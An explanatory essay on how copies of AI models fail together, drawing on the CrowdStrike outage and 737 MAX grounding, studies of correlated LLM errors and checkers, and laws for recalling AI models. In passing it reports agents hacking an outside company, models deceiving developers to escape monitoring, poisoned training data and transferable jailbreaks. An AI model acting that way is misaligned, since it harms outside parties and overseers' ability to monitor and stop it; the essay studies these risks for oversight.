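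CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been switched off or offline, but it did not repair those that had already crashed. These had failed almost together, but they recovered one by one because someone had to work on each directly. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. Most of the hospital services whose recovery they could time were back within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days.

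Five days after the outage, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company and $143 million per airline. Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $0.86 billion, according to the breakdown in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The $5.4 billion total is a quick estimate by a company that sells insurance for such outages, and it omits smaller firms and most of the world, so the full cost was probably higher.

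Insurance covered little of this. Parametrix expected policies to pay 10 to 20 percent of the losses, because many large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves and have low limits on the rest. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube also expected most of the damage to be uninsured, Gorelick (2024) reports. Even so, CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, which could make this the worst event in 20 years of cyber insurance, according to CIO Dive. An insurer can use the premiums of customers who did not crash to pay for one who did, but this works badly when all of them crash on the same morning.

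### An attack that works more than once

An attacker who finds a trigger can use it on one copy at a time, which may keep it secret for longer, or on every copy at once, which leaves defenders no time to respond. SC Media UK reported that Hans de Vries, chief operating officer of the EU's cybersecurity agency, worried that CrowdStrike's accident had given attackers ideas, because "it was one mechanism that started the entire process".

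Once a way around an AI model's safeguards is online, other attackers can copy it. The early failures give warning, but the warning quickly becomes less useful. Suppose one person uses the method on the first day, and the number of daily uses then doubles every day. A developer who blocks the method at the end of the third day has allowed seven uses, while one who takes ten days has allowed 1,023.

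### How long the first failure takes, and how many follow

For triggers that strike copies independently, the timing follows from the size of the fleet. Suppose N copies are running and each meets its trigger at a constant rate r. The fleet as a whole then meets triggers at a rate of Nr, so the average wait for the first failure is

1 ÷ (Nr)

If people need a time T to recognise that failure and stop the other copies, the expected number of further failures is

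NrT

We can apply a purely illustrative rate of one failure per million copy-hours to the 387 Boeing 737 MAXs that existed in March 2019 and to ten million running copies of an AI model.

| | 387 aircraft | 10 million AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first failure | About 2,600 operating hours | 6 minutes |
| Further failures during a 24-hour response | About 0.01 | 240 |
| Response time that allows one further failure on average | About 2,600 operating hours | 6 minutes |

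The aircraft figures assume that the whole fleet flies around the clock. If each aircraft flies ten hours a day, the first failure takes about 260 days to occur. If the regulator then needs a day to act, the risk that a second aircraft fails in the meantime is at most about 1 percent. The AI model has the same flaw, at the same rate, but its developer would have to act within six minutes to expect only one more failure.

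A large fleet does at least produce evidence quickly. The AI copies would produce 20 similar failures in two hours, enough to make coincidence very unlikely. The aircraft would need almost six years of continuous flying to produce as many, so regulators have to argue about one or two crashes. Most chatbot failures also do far less harm than a plane crash, so 240 of them may be tolerable, depending on what the copies are doing.

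This assumes somebody notices the first failure. If people report only one in 1,000 failures, the developer of the AI model waits an average of 100 hours for the first report, by which time about 1,000 copies have failed. Shortening the response from a day to an hour would prevent 230 failures, while raising the share that people report to one in 100 would prevent about 900, because the first report would arrive sooner.

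### Adding a shared trigger

Real fleets face both kinds of trigger, and reliability engineers have models that combine them. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, a report issued by Boeing's research laboratories, imagine two components exposed to three independent kinds of "shock". One kind destroys only the first component, another destroys only the second, and the third destroys both. If the shocks arrive at rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₁₂, the chance that the first component lasts beyond time s and the second beyond time t is

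exp[−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t)]

The last term contains the larger of the two times because both components survive only if the shared shock hasn't happened by then. The chance that they fail at the same instant is λ₁₂ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂). One of the paper's examples is a jet engine that explodes and destroys the engine next to it.

Suppose two components each fail on average once a year. If they share no shocks, the first failure comes after an average of six months. If half of each component's risk comes from shared shocks, the average is eight months, and one time in three both fail together. If all the risk is shared, both fail together after an average of a year. Marshall and Olkin prove the general result that, for components with given individual lifetimes, shared shocks raise both the chance that all of them survive and the chance that all of them fail. A fleet with mostly shared triggers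 can therefore have a cleaner record than one whose copies fail separately, until a shared trigger causes many copies to fail at once.

The model becomes unwieldy for large fleets, because every possible group of components needs its own shock rate. Ten components already need 1,023. The binomial failure rate model, which the engineer William Vesely devised, replaces all these groups with one kind of shared shock. According to *Estimators for the binomial failures rate common-cause model*, each shock gives every component the same chance of failing, and components can also fail without a shock. If shocks arrive at rate μ and each copy fails with probability p when one arrives, a shock takes out an average of Np copies, and the total failure rate for a single copy is

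r + μp

Suppose a shared trigger arrives once a year and affects 1 percent of the ten million AI copies, causing 100,000 failures at once. The independent triggers in the table cause about 88,000 failures a year, or ten an hour. An individual user would have almost the same chance of being affected either way, and would find it hard to tell the two apart. But a hospital, a bank or an emergency service must find people to take over the work, which is harder when 100,000 failures happen in a minute than when ten happen in an hour.

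The binomial model can underestimate how often a main system and its backup fail together. It assumes that each copy hit by a shock fails independently with probability p, so if p is 1 percent, both would fail in one shock out of 10,000. But Ariane's two units received the same data and ran the same software. If 1 percent of shocks contain a number that neither unit can store, both fail in one shock out of 100. Kelly and Hemphill compared several methods on simulated data and found that the binomial estimators did best when shared failures were extremely rare, but could underestimate the danger when failures departed from the model's pattern.

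These models are also hard to use early on, because a single failure might come from an independent trigger or from a shared shock that happened to take out only one copy. The record may not show which it was, but the possibility of a shared shock is a reason to stop the fleet sooner.

### What a grounding can still prevent

When failures are staggered, a grounding can save every aircraft that has not yet met the conditions that trigger the flaw. After the first Comet or MAX crash, that was almost the whole fleet. When failures are simultaneous, most of the exposed copies have already failed by the time the order arrives. Stopping the rest may help a little, as when CrowdStrike withdrew its update before more computers came online, but the main purpose is to prevent a repeat.

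Preventing a repeat may not require a grounding, though, if someone can control what triggers the flaw. NATS added a filter to keep similar flight plans away from its software. CrowdStrike withdrew one file before correcting the program that had misread it, and 787 operators reset a counter for years before the permanent fix became mandatory. In all these cases the flaw remained for a while, but engineers knew what triggered it and could prevent that trigger. Nobody could do that for the MAX, because its trigger was a sensor failure, and sensor failures can't be ruled out.

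A company can also turn a simultaneous failure into a staggered one by releasing an update in stages, which CrowdStrike promised to do after the outage. If the July update had gone to 1 percent of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company could have halted the release. However, staging delays the other 99 percent's protection against any new threat the update addresses. It also works only for flaws that appear before the next stage begins. A trial of a few hours would have caught CrowdStrike's error, but even a six-month trial would have missed the flaw in the 787's counter.

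### Harm that never looks like an accident

The timing formulas start from the first recognisable failure, but some flaws cause failures everywhere from the first day, none of which looks like an accident. Suppose companies use an AI model to screen job applications, and it wrongly rejects 3 percent of qualified applicants where human screeners would have rejected 2 percent. Over ten million qualified applicants, that is 100,000 more people turned away. Each receives an ordinary rejection, and the employer never learns that the applicant was qualified.

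No single case can reveal this flaw, because people make the same mistake nearly as often. An investigator would have to compare the model's decisions with human ones, and by the usual statistical standards would need about 3,800 qualified applicants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Someone would also have to establish which applicants were qualified without relying on either the model's decisions or the human ones. A grounding would work here, since every day without the model would spare people the extra rejections. But no event would prompt anyone to consider one, so T may run to years.

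Even obvious failures can be hard to count. Tully and colleagues could measure the CrowdStrike outage in hospitals only because they were already scanning hospital networks for signs of ransomware, and they knew of no US organization able to monitor such systems nationally in near real time. Their method checks whether a hospital's services respond, so it would have missed a service that stayed online but gave slightly wrong answers.

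## How strongly do AI models fail together?

A second model is useful as a checker or a fallback only if it gets right some of what the first gets wrong. Reliability engineers often sum up how far two redundant units fall short of this with the beta factor, β. It is the share of each unit's failures that come from causes it has in common with the other. If each unit fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

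βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, which make both units fail, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the result is about the same as for the earlier pair of sensors with a shared design flaw. Joint failure is roughly 100 times more likely than if the units failed independently, even though nine in ten failures are separate.

The backup in this example is still useful. Once one unit has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about β, so a backup with β = 0.1 covers about nine failures in ten, while one with β close to 1 covers almost none. Studies of AI models don't usually report β, but many measure how often models make the same mistakes.

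### Copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 publicly downloadable models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and collected about 2.5 million answers. They split the error in each answer into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the answer's deviation from that average. In the typical model, the shared part made up 91 percent of the variance.

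The deviations were independent from copy to copy, so averaging removed them just as theory predicts. There was simply very little to remove. If the errors in N answers have a correlation of ρ, the answers are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At the measured correlation of 0.906, thirty copies are worth 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7 percent, when it would have fallen by 74 to 79 percent if the copies had not shared a bias on each question. Letting copies see one another's answers and revise them shrank the spread of answers by 93 percent but left the shared error where it was. A user who took the agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

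These were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest models. Other studies found similar results on different tasks. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of people. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent. Using five runs instead of one did not improve results for the worst-represented group. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents and found that taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction. Voting corrected some wrong answers but also overruled some right ones. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a small Qwen model produced many plans for a task, and the most common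 plan was selected. When that plan was wrong, a fresh run picked the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 cases.

Repeated sampling once brought large gains. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which voting among a model's own answers raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gets a problem right 40 percent of the time and spreads its other attempts over a dozen wrong answers, the right answer easily wins the vote. But if 50 percent of its attempts make the same mistake, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain. The gain from voting also tends to shrink as models become more accurate.

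*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to remedy shared failures in a mathematics competition by giving each copy different instructions. It told some copies to start with small cases and others to work backwards, and found that this did not help.

### What a checker misses

Checking is often easier than answering, so a copy might catch a mistake that it would have made itself. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out what this depends on when one AI model writes software and another reviews it. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a mistake on a given task, and t the chance that the checker would miss it. The chance that a mistake gets through is

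average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the same tasks are hard for the writer and the checker. Suppose one task in ten is hard. On hard tasks the writer errs 20 percent of the time and the checker misses half the mistakes. On easy tasks the figures are 1 percent and 5 percent. Multiplying the average rates gives fewer than three undetected mistakes per 1,000 tasks, but the true figure is about ten.

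A company that tested the checker by planting mistakes evenly across all tasks could badly overestimate it, because the checker would miss only 9.5 percent of those mistakes but 36 percent of the ones the writer actually makes. Ghanem proposes comparing these two rates to measure how independent a checker is. An ordinary program that scans code for known faults, or a mathematical proof, can be a more independent check than another model for the kinds of fault it covers, but neither helps if the specification is wrong.

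Ghanem hypothesizes that the covariance is larger when writer and checker come from the same model family, because a model is less likely to flag a pattern it tends to produce itself. This is plausible, but nobody had yet measured it directly across writing, defending and attacking software.

### Separately written programs

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to protect critical systems from software faults by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 students at two universities write a program from the same specification without communicating. The program used radar readings to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Across a million random test cases, the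 versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 test cases to be admitted, and 48 did. Those 48 programs then ran on the same million random cases.

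At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. This comparison understates how strongly the failures were linked, because one program failed 10,469 times and its chance overlaps with the others account for most of the 115. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected if they had failed independently.

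Most of this came from one misunderstanding. Two of the 15 conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, even though a much smaller one would contain them. This error appeared in programs from different tools and in different languages, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

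Ron and colleagues then tried every possible team of three programs and took the majority result.

| | Single programs | Majority votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Mean failures in a million cases | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures in a million cases | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting helped partly because 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Any three-program team with at least two of these is safe whatever the third program does, and there are 10,296 such teams. Voting also neutralised one program's 10,469 failures, which no other program matched. Those failures account for more than half of the single-program average of 387. Without that program the average would be about 173, so the improvement to 131 would be much smaller.

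A vote of three programs made it less likely that the shared circle mistake would decide the result, but voting did almost nothing for a team in which two programs had the mistake. The 5,452 teams that failed at all failed about 416 times each on average, nearly as often as the worst team.

The experiment used a single specification, and each combination of tool, model and language produced only one program. The programs' outputs were also easy to compare bit by bit. Two AI models' essays or medical explanations can differ in wording while making the same error, which makes it harder to hold a vote among models.

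### Different developers, same wrong answers

A fallback model from another company will usually have different weights, and perhaps a different architecture, but it can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random.

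After allowing for other factors, models from the same company agreed more, but only by about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection. A customer using one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection against wrong answers.

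Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81 percent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, they score about 0.46 on a measure where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher, even when they compared only models from different developers.

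They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges rated models similar to themselves more highly than accuracy could explain. One large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41. A checker from another family may therefore be less lenient than one from the same family, but it is still likely to pass mistakes it would have made itself.

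Both studies used multiple-choice tests, which may exaggerate how alike models are. Some wrong options are much more plausible than others, and when the answer key is wrong, models that choose the right answer are all marked wrong for the same choice. But shared mistakes can still do harm when the wrong option is plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one of the 15 chose the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions.

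Models' errors are also correlated when they give open answers, though using different models helps somewhat. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation test, the correlation between errors was 0.906 for copies of one model and 0.591 for different models. Even at the lower correlation, thirty answers from different models would be worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than single-model teams of those same models, but no mixed team significantly beat the best model's single-model team.

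Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The measure itself produces part of that correlation, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models were also old, and some had probably seen the outcomes of some questions in training, though excluding the questions they may have seen barely changed the figure. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 models, shows mathematically that when errors are correlated in this way, adding members to a committee cannot remove all of its error.

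### Choosing a more different model

If a different company's name is weak evidence of independence, a customer needs some other way to choose a fallback. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested one that needs no access to weights or training data. They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran them through a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

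(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

When two texts share many patterns, the compressor can reuse them, so the joined file is barely larger than one text alone and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance they could predict from scrambled versions of the same texts, so that the rest would reflect how the models order their words rather than which characters they use.

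They compared the result with the same models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Pairs scored about 0.14 whether or not their answers had similar meanings, so comparing meanings did not help identify which models fail together.

The method could be a useful screening test, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. The overall association was modest, and on six of the ten individual benchmarks it could have been zero. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen this way performs better.

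### One misleading input for every model

Models that usually make different mistakes can still fail together if they all receive the same bad information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this in a simulated market. They first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This part was more alike in more capable pairs, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found. Averaging over any number of such models could reduce the variance of the unexplained part by only about half.

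AI traders then replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As long as the AI traders had decent information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. Their shared behaviour helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

In the last experiment, every trader saw eight comments each round claiming that the fair-value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI models, the gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Two Anthropic models and one Google model, each tested in its own market, all did badly. The comments also told the traders to use the lower figure, so the traders were partly following instructions rather than judging poorly, and a market with one simulated asset is much simpler than a real stock exchange. But an attacker could also supply instructions along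 with false news, and switching from one of these models to another would not have restored a sound market.

Attacks can also carry over more directly. Ghanem lists inputs crafted to fool one model that also fool others with related ancestry. Poisoned documents on the public internet could also affect several models, since more than one developer may train on them. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that separately built models may share vulnerabilities. If a model is withdrawn because of an attack, engineers should therefore try that attack on the fallback before sending it any users.

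### Which flaws a fallback escapes

Benchmark correlations don't show whether a fallback model has a particular flaw, because they mostly measure mistakes that many models are prone to. A fault introduced by one bad training run, or by one developer's filter, may be absent from a rival's model even if the two score alike on every test. Rolling back to an earlier version may not help, though, if the flaw is older than the current version. Older models could reportedly reproduce the behaviour that people had flagged in Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

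Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically when retraining would produce a model without the flaw. Some mistakes come from random choices made during training. If those choices cause a given mistake in 30 percent of runs, three separate runs on the same data will all make it only 2.7 percent of the time. Other mistakes come from gaps in the data. If one qualified job applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, a sample of 3,000 applicants has about a 5 percent chance of containing nobody from it. When that happens, every model trained on that sample may reject such applicants. Doubling the data cuts that chance to about 0.25 percent, but training more models on the same data doesn't reduce it.

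Real developers have far more data than this, but much of it comes from the same public internet. A gap or a false claim in that shared data can affect models that have nothing else in common.

### The argument against monoculture, and the reply

When many institutions rely on the same system or very similar ones, this is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that institutions can each have good reason to adopt the most accurate algorithm and yet do worse as a group than they would with less accurate but independent judgments.

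Sharing an algorithm can raise a person's risk of being rejected everywhere. Suppose three banks use the same algorithm, and it wrongly rejects 5 percent of good loan applicants. That 5 percent would be rejected by all three banks. If each bank instead used independent staff who wrongly rejected 10 percent, only one good applicant in 1,000 would be rejected by all three. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about general-purpose AI, warning that reliance on a few models creates single points of failure.

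Using different models restores only some of the lost independence. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked an AI model at random, around 20 percent got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error.

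Raghavan has since argued for the other side, with Hedden, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. An applicant whom the first employer rejects may be next on the list when the second one hires. In simulations, Kim and colleagues found that hired applicants got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose.

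This reply works best when something else limits how many people lose out. It is much weaker for a hospital whose AI model misses a dangerous drug combination, because one patient's bad advice does not free up good advice for another. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that several algorithms can do better than one when they hold different information and each is about as good as the single one. Combining them into one large algorithm could recover that advantage, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical.

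Their other point, which applies more directly to groundings, is that when one algorithm makes all the decisions, investigators can trace a pattern of unfair results back to it and correct it once. With many algorithms, the same pattern may come from an interaction that nobody at any one company can see. Aviation benefits from uniformity in the same way, since one software redesign could correct MCAS on every 737 MAX.

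The earlier example of ten million copies with one failure per million copy-hours shows a benefit and a drawback of relying on a single model. If all ten million run one flawed model, the first failure comes after six minutes on average, and one fix protects everybody. If ten unrelated models share the work equally and each has its own flaw with the same failure rate, each flaw takes an hour on average to appear, and ten developers have to find and fix ten different problems. But any one developer can withdraw its model while the other nine keep running, and nine in ten users would be unaffected.

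## What would it mean to ground an AI model?

An order grounding an AI model would have to define which copies it covers, what makes them unsafe, what must stop and what would allow a return to service. Somebody would also need the power to issue it. As of late 2026, the law settles only some of these points. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares how the law stops escalators, trains, aircraft and AI systems, and argues that an off-switch is only part of the problem, because somebody also has to decide who may use it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

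### Which copies share the flaw

The nearest equivalent in an AI model to an aircraft type's approved drawings is its weights, but the public uses a product built around them. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one model under two names, as Perez describes. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. An error about drug doses learned in training would be in both products, while a gap in the classifiers would be a flaw only in Fable.

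It therefore makes sense to define the type as everything that shares the flaw, which could be one product, one version or a whole family of models trained from the same base. Aviation regulators make a similar judgment when they extend an order to related aircraft, as the FAA did from the MD-11 to the DC-10. AI engineers have no drawings to compare, but once they know what triggers the flaw, they can test every related model the same afternoon. If the flaw shows up only occasionally, a few clean results are weak evidence that a model doesn't have it.

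Modified copies complicate grounding. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or puts its own name on it, legally becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. Perez points out that the duty to act can then fall on a company less able to stop the system than the original developer, which may still be running the model. In aviation, by contrast, the holder of the type certificate has to develop the design change.

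### What counts as unsafe

When every copy of a model has identical weights, a regulator can easily conclude that an unsafe condition in one is likely to exist in the others. Deciding what counts as unsafe is harder for a model than for an aircraft, because no regulator has certified the model against a list of requirements, and every widely used model gives some harmful answers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July that has not become law, would define when the government could order an AI system shut down. Its "covered incidents" include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, and concealment of a capability from a monitor. Incidents during structured testing do not count. The government could use this emergency power only after a covered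 incident, so the power would not apply to a model with a dangerous flaw that had not yet caused one, like the flaw in the Comet's window corners before any Comet broke up.

A lower threshold for grounding a model would catch more flaws early, but ordinary mistakes would also trigger it. If a model answers 100 million requests a day and one answer in a million contains dangerous advice, it gives dangerous advice 100 times a day. Whether that is an unsafe condition depends on what the advice concerns, what people would have used instead, and how often that alternative is wrong.

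### Measures short of a stop, and beyond it

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early proposal for dealing with dangerous models already in use. Its measures range from blocking individual users and limiting the number of requests, through removing features and prohibiting high-stakes uses, to a full shutdown. The table lists such measures roughly in order of severity.

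| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New safeguard classifier | Triggers that the classifier recognises | The flaw in the weights, and triggers that the classifier misses |
| Disabled feature or tool | Harmful actions through that tool | Harmful text, and actions through other tools |
| Limits to vetted users or low-risk uses | Attacks by strangers, or failures where they would do most harm | The flaw, for everyone who still has access |
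| Rollback | Flaws introduced since the earlier version | Older flaws, including any that the newer version had fixed |
| Withdrawal of one version | Every flaw in that version, wherever the developer controls access | The same flaws in related models |
| Withdrawal of a family | Flaws inherited from shared training | Flaws that other developers' models also have |
| Halt across providers | Flaws common to the industry's data or methods, in hosted models | Downloaded copies, and users with nothing to switch to |

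The first three resemble the speed limits that the FAA put on the Lockheed Electra, because people can keep using the model. The last three are full groundings, although with a rollback, a replacement is ready for the grounded version.

The milder measures work better in combination. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 percent of the variations on a dangerous request, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 300 variations has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer also suspends an account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10 percent per account. Attackers can open more accounts, so suspension works best where the developer checks who its users are.

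Restricting a model to vetted users can also fail. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping a compromised model available to approved customers, then withdraws it completely because attackers might break into those customers' accounts. They also suggest that some restrictions should take effect automatically when failures spread quickly. With ten million copies and a failure every six minutes, more failures would probably occur before a committee could meet. The later paper *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need to set thresholds for these measures and log and monitor their models continuously.

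A halt across providers needs the most justification. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", faulting officials for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. As Perez recounts, the government then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The court's objection would also apply to halting different companies' models, though not to halting copies of one model version, because their weights are identical. A regulator would therefore want evidence that each company's model had the flaw.

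### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

The 737 MAX order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It is less obvious what an AI agent should do if the order arrives mid-task. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. Stopping the model prevents new instructions, but instructions already issued may still take effect, and none of these interventions can unsend an email or reverse a payment.

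Stopping a system can also create a hazard. In July 2013 firefighters put out a fire in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked at Nantes, Quebec, and left the locomotive's engine off. The train's air brakes needed a running engine, so they gradually lost pressure. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new system could likewise leave doctors with two incomplete lists. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems call for a stop button that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define a safe state.

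### Who could order a stop

A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, much as Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own 737 MAXs, but developers have promised less. Perez finds that Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay development and deployment in some circumstances, OpenAI's commits it to halt further development at a critical level of capability until it has specified safeguards, and Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model from release. None of the three provides for halting a model already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard goes a little further by requiring developers to describe how they would roll a system back and how long this would take to reach every endpoint.

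Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model already on the market, as necessary, if they find that it poses an unacceptable systemic risk. But each company makes that finding itself. O'Brien and colleagues explain that relying on developers is risky because a company that withdraws a model may lose money and reputation, while less cautious competitors gain customers.

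The European Commission has the strongest public power over a general-purpose model. *Article 93* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, lets it request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

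These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The remark followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). One difficulty may be that the agents were taking part in an internal test, while Article 93 concerns models on the market.

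Under Article 93, the Commission, like the FAA, can act against a whole model without waiting for a disaster. But the article has no emergency timetable and no conditions for lifting a restriction. The Commission also has far less capacity to investigate than the FAA. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect.

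No American body has power over AI models in general equivalent to the FAA's power over aircraft. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see powerful models up to 30 days before their wider release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for developing or distributing models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In June 2026 the government acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 using export controls, which deal with foreign access rather than safety.

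State laws mainly require disclosure. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, developers must report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California, and will have 72 hours in New York when the current text of its law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require them to tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez notes that neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model.

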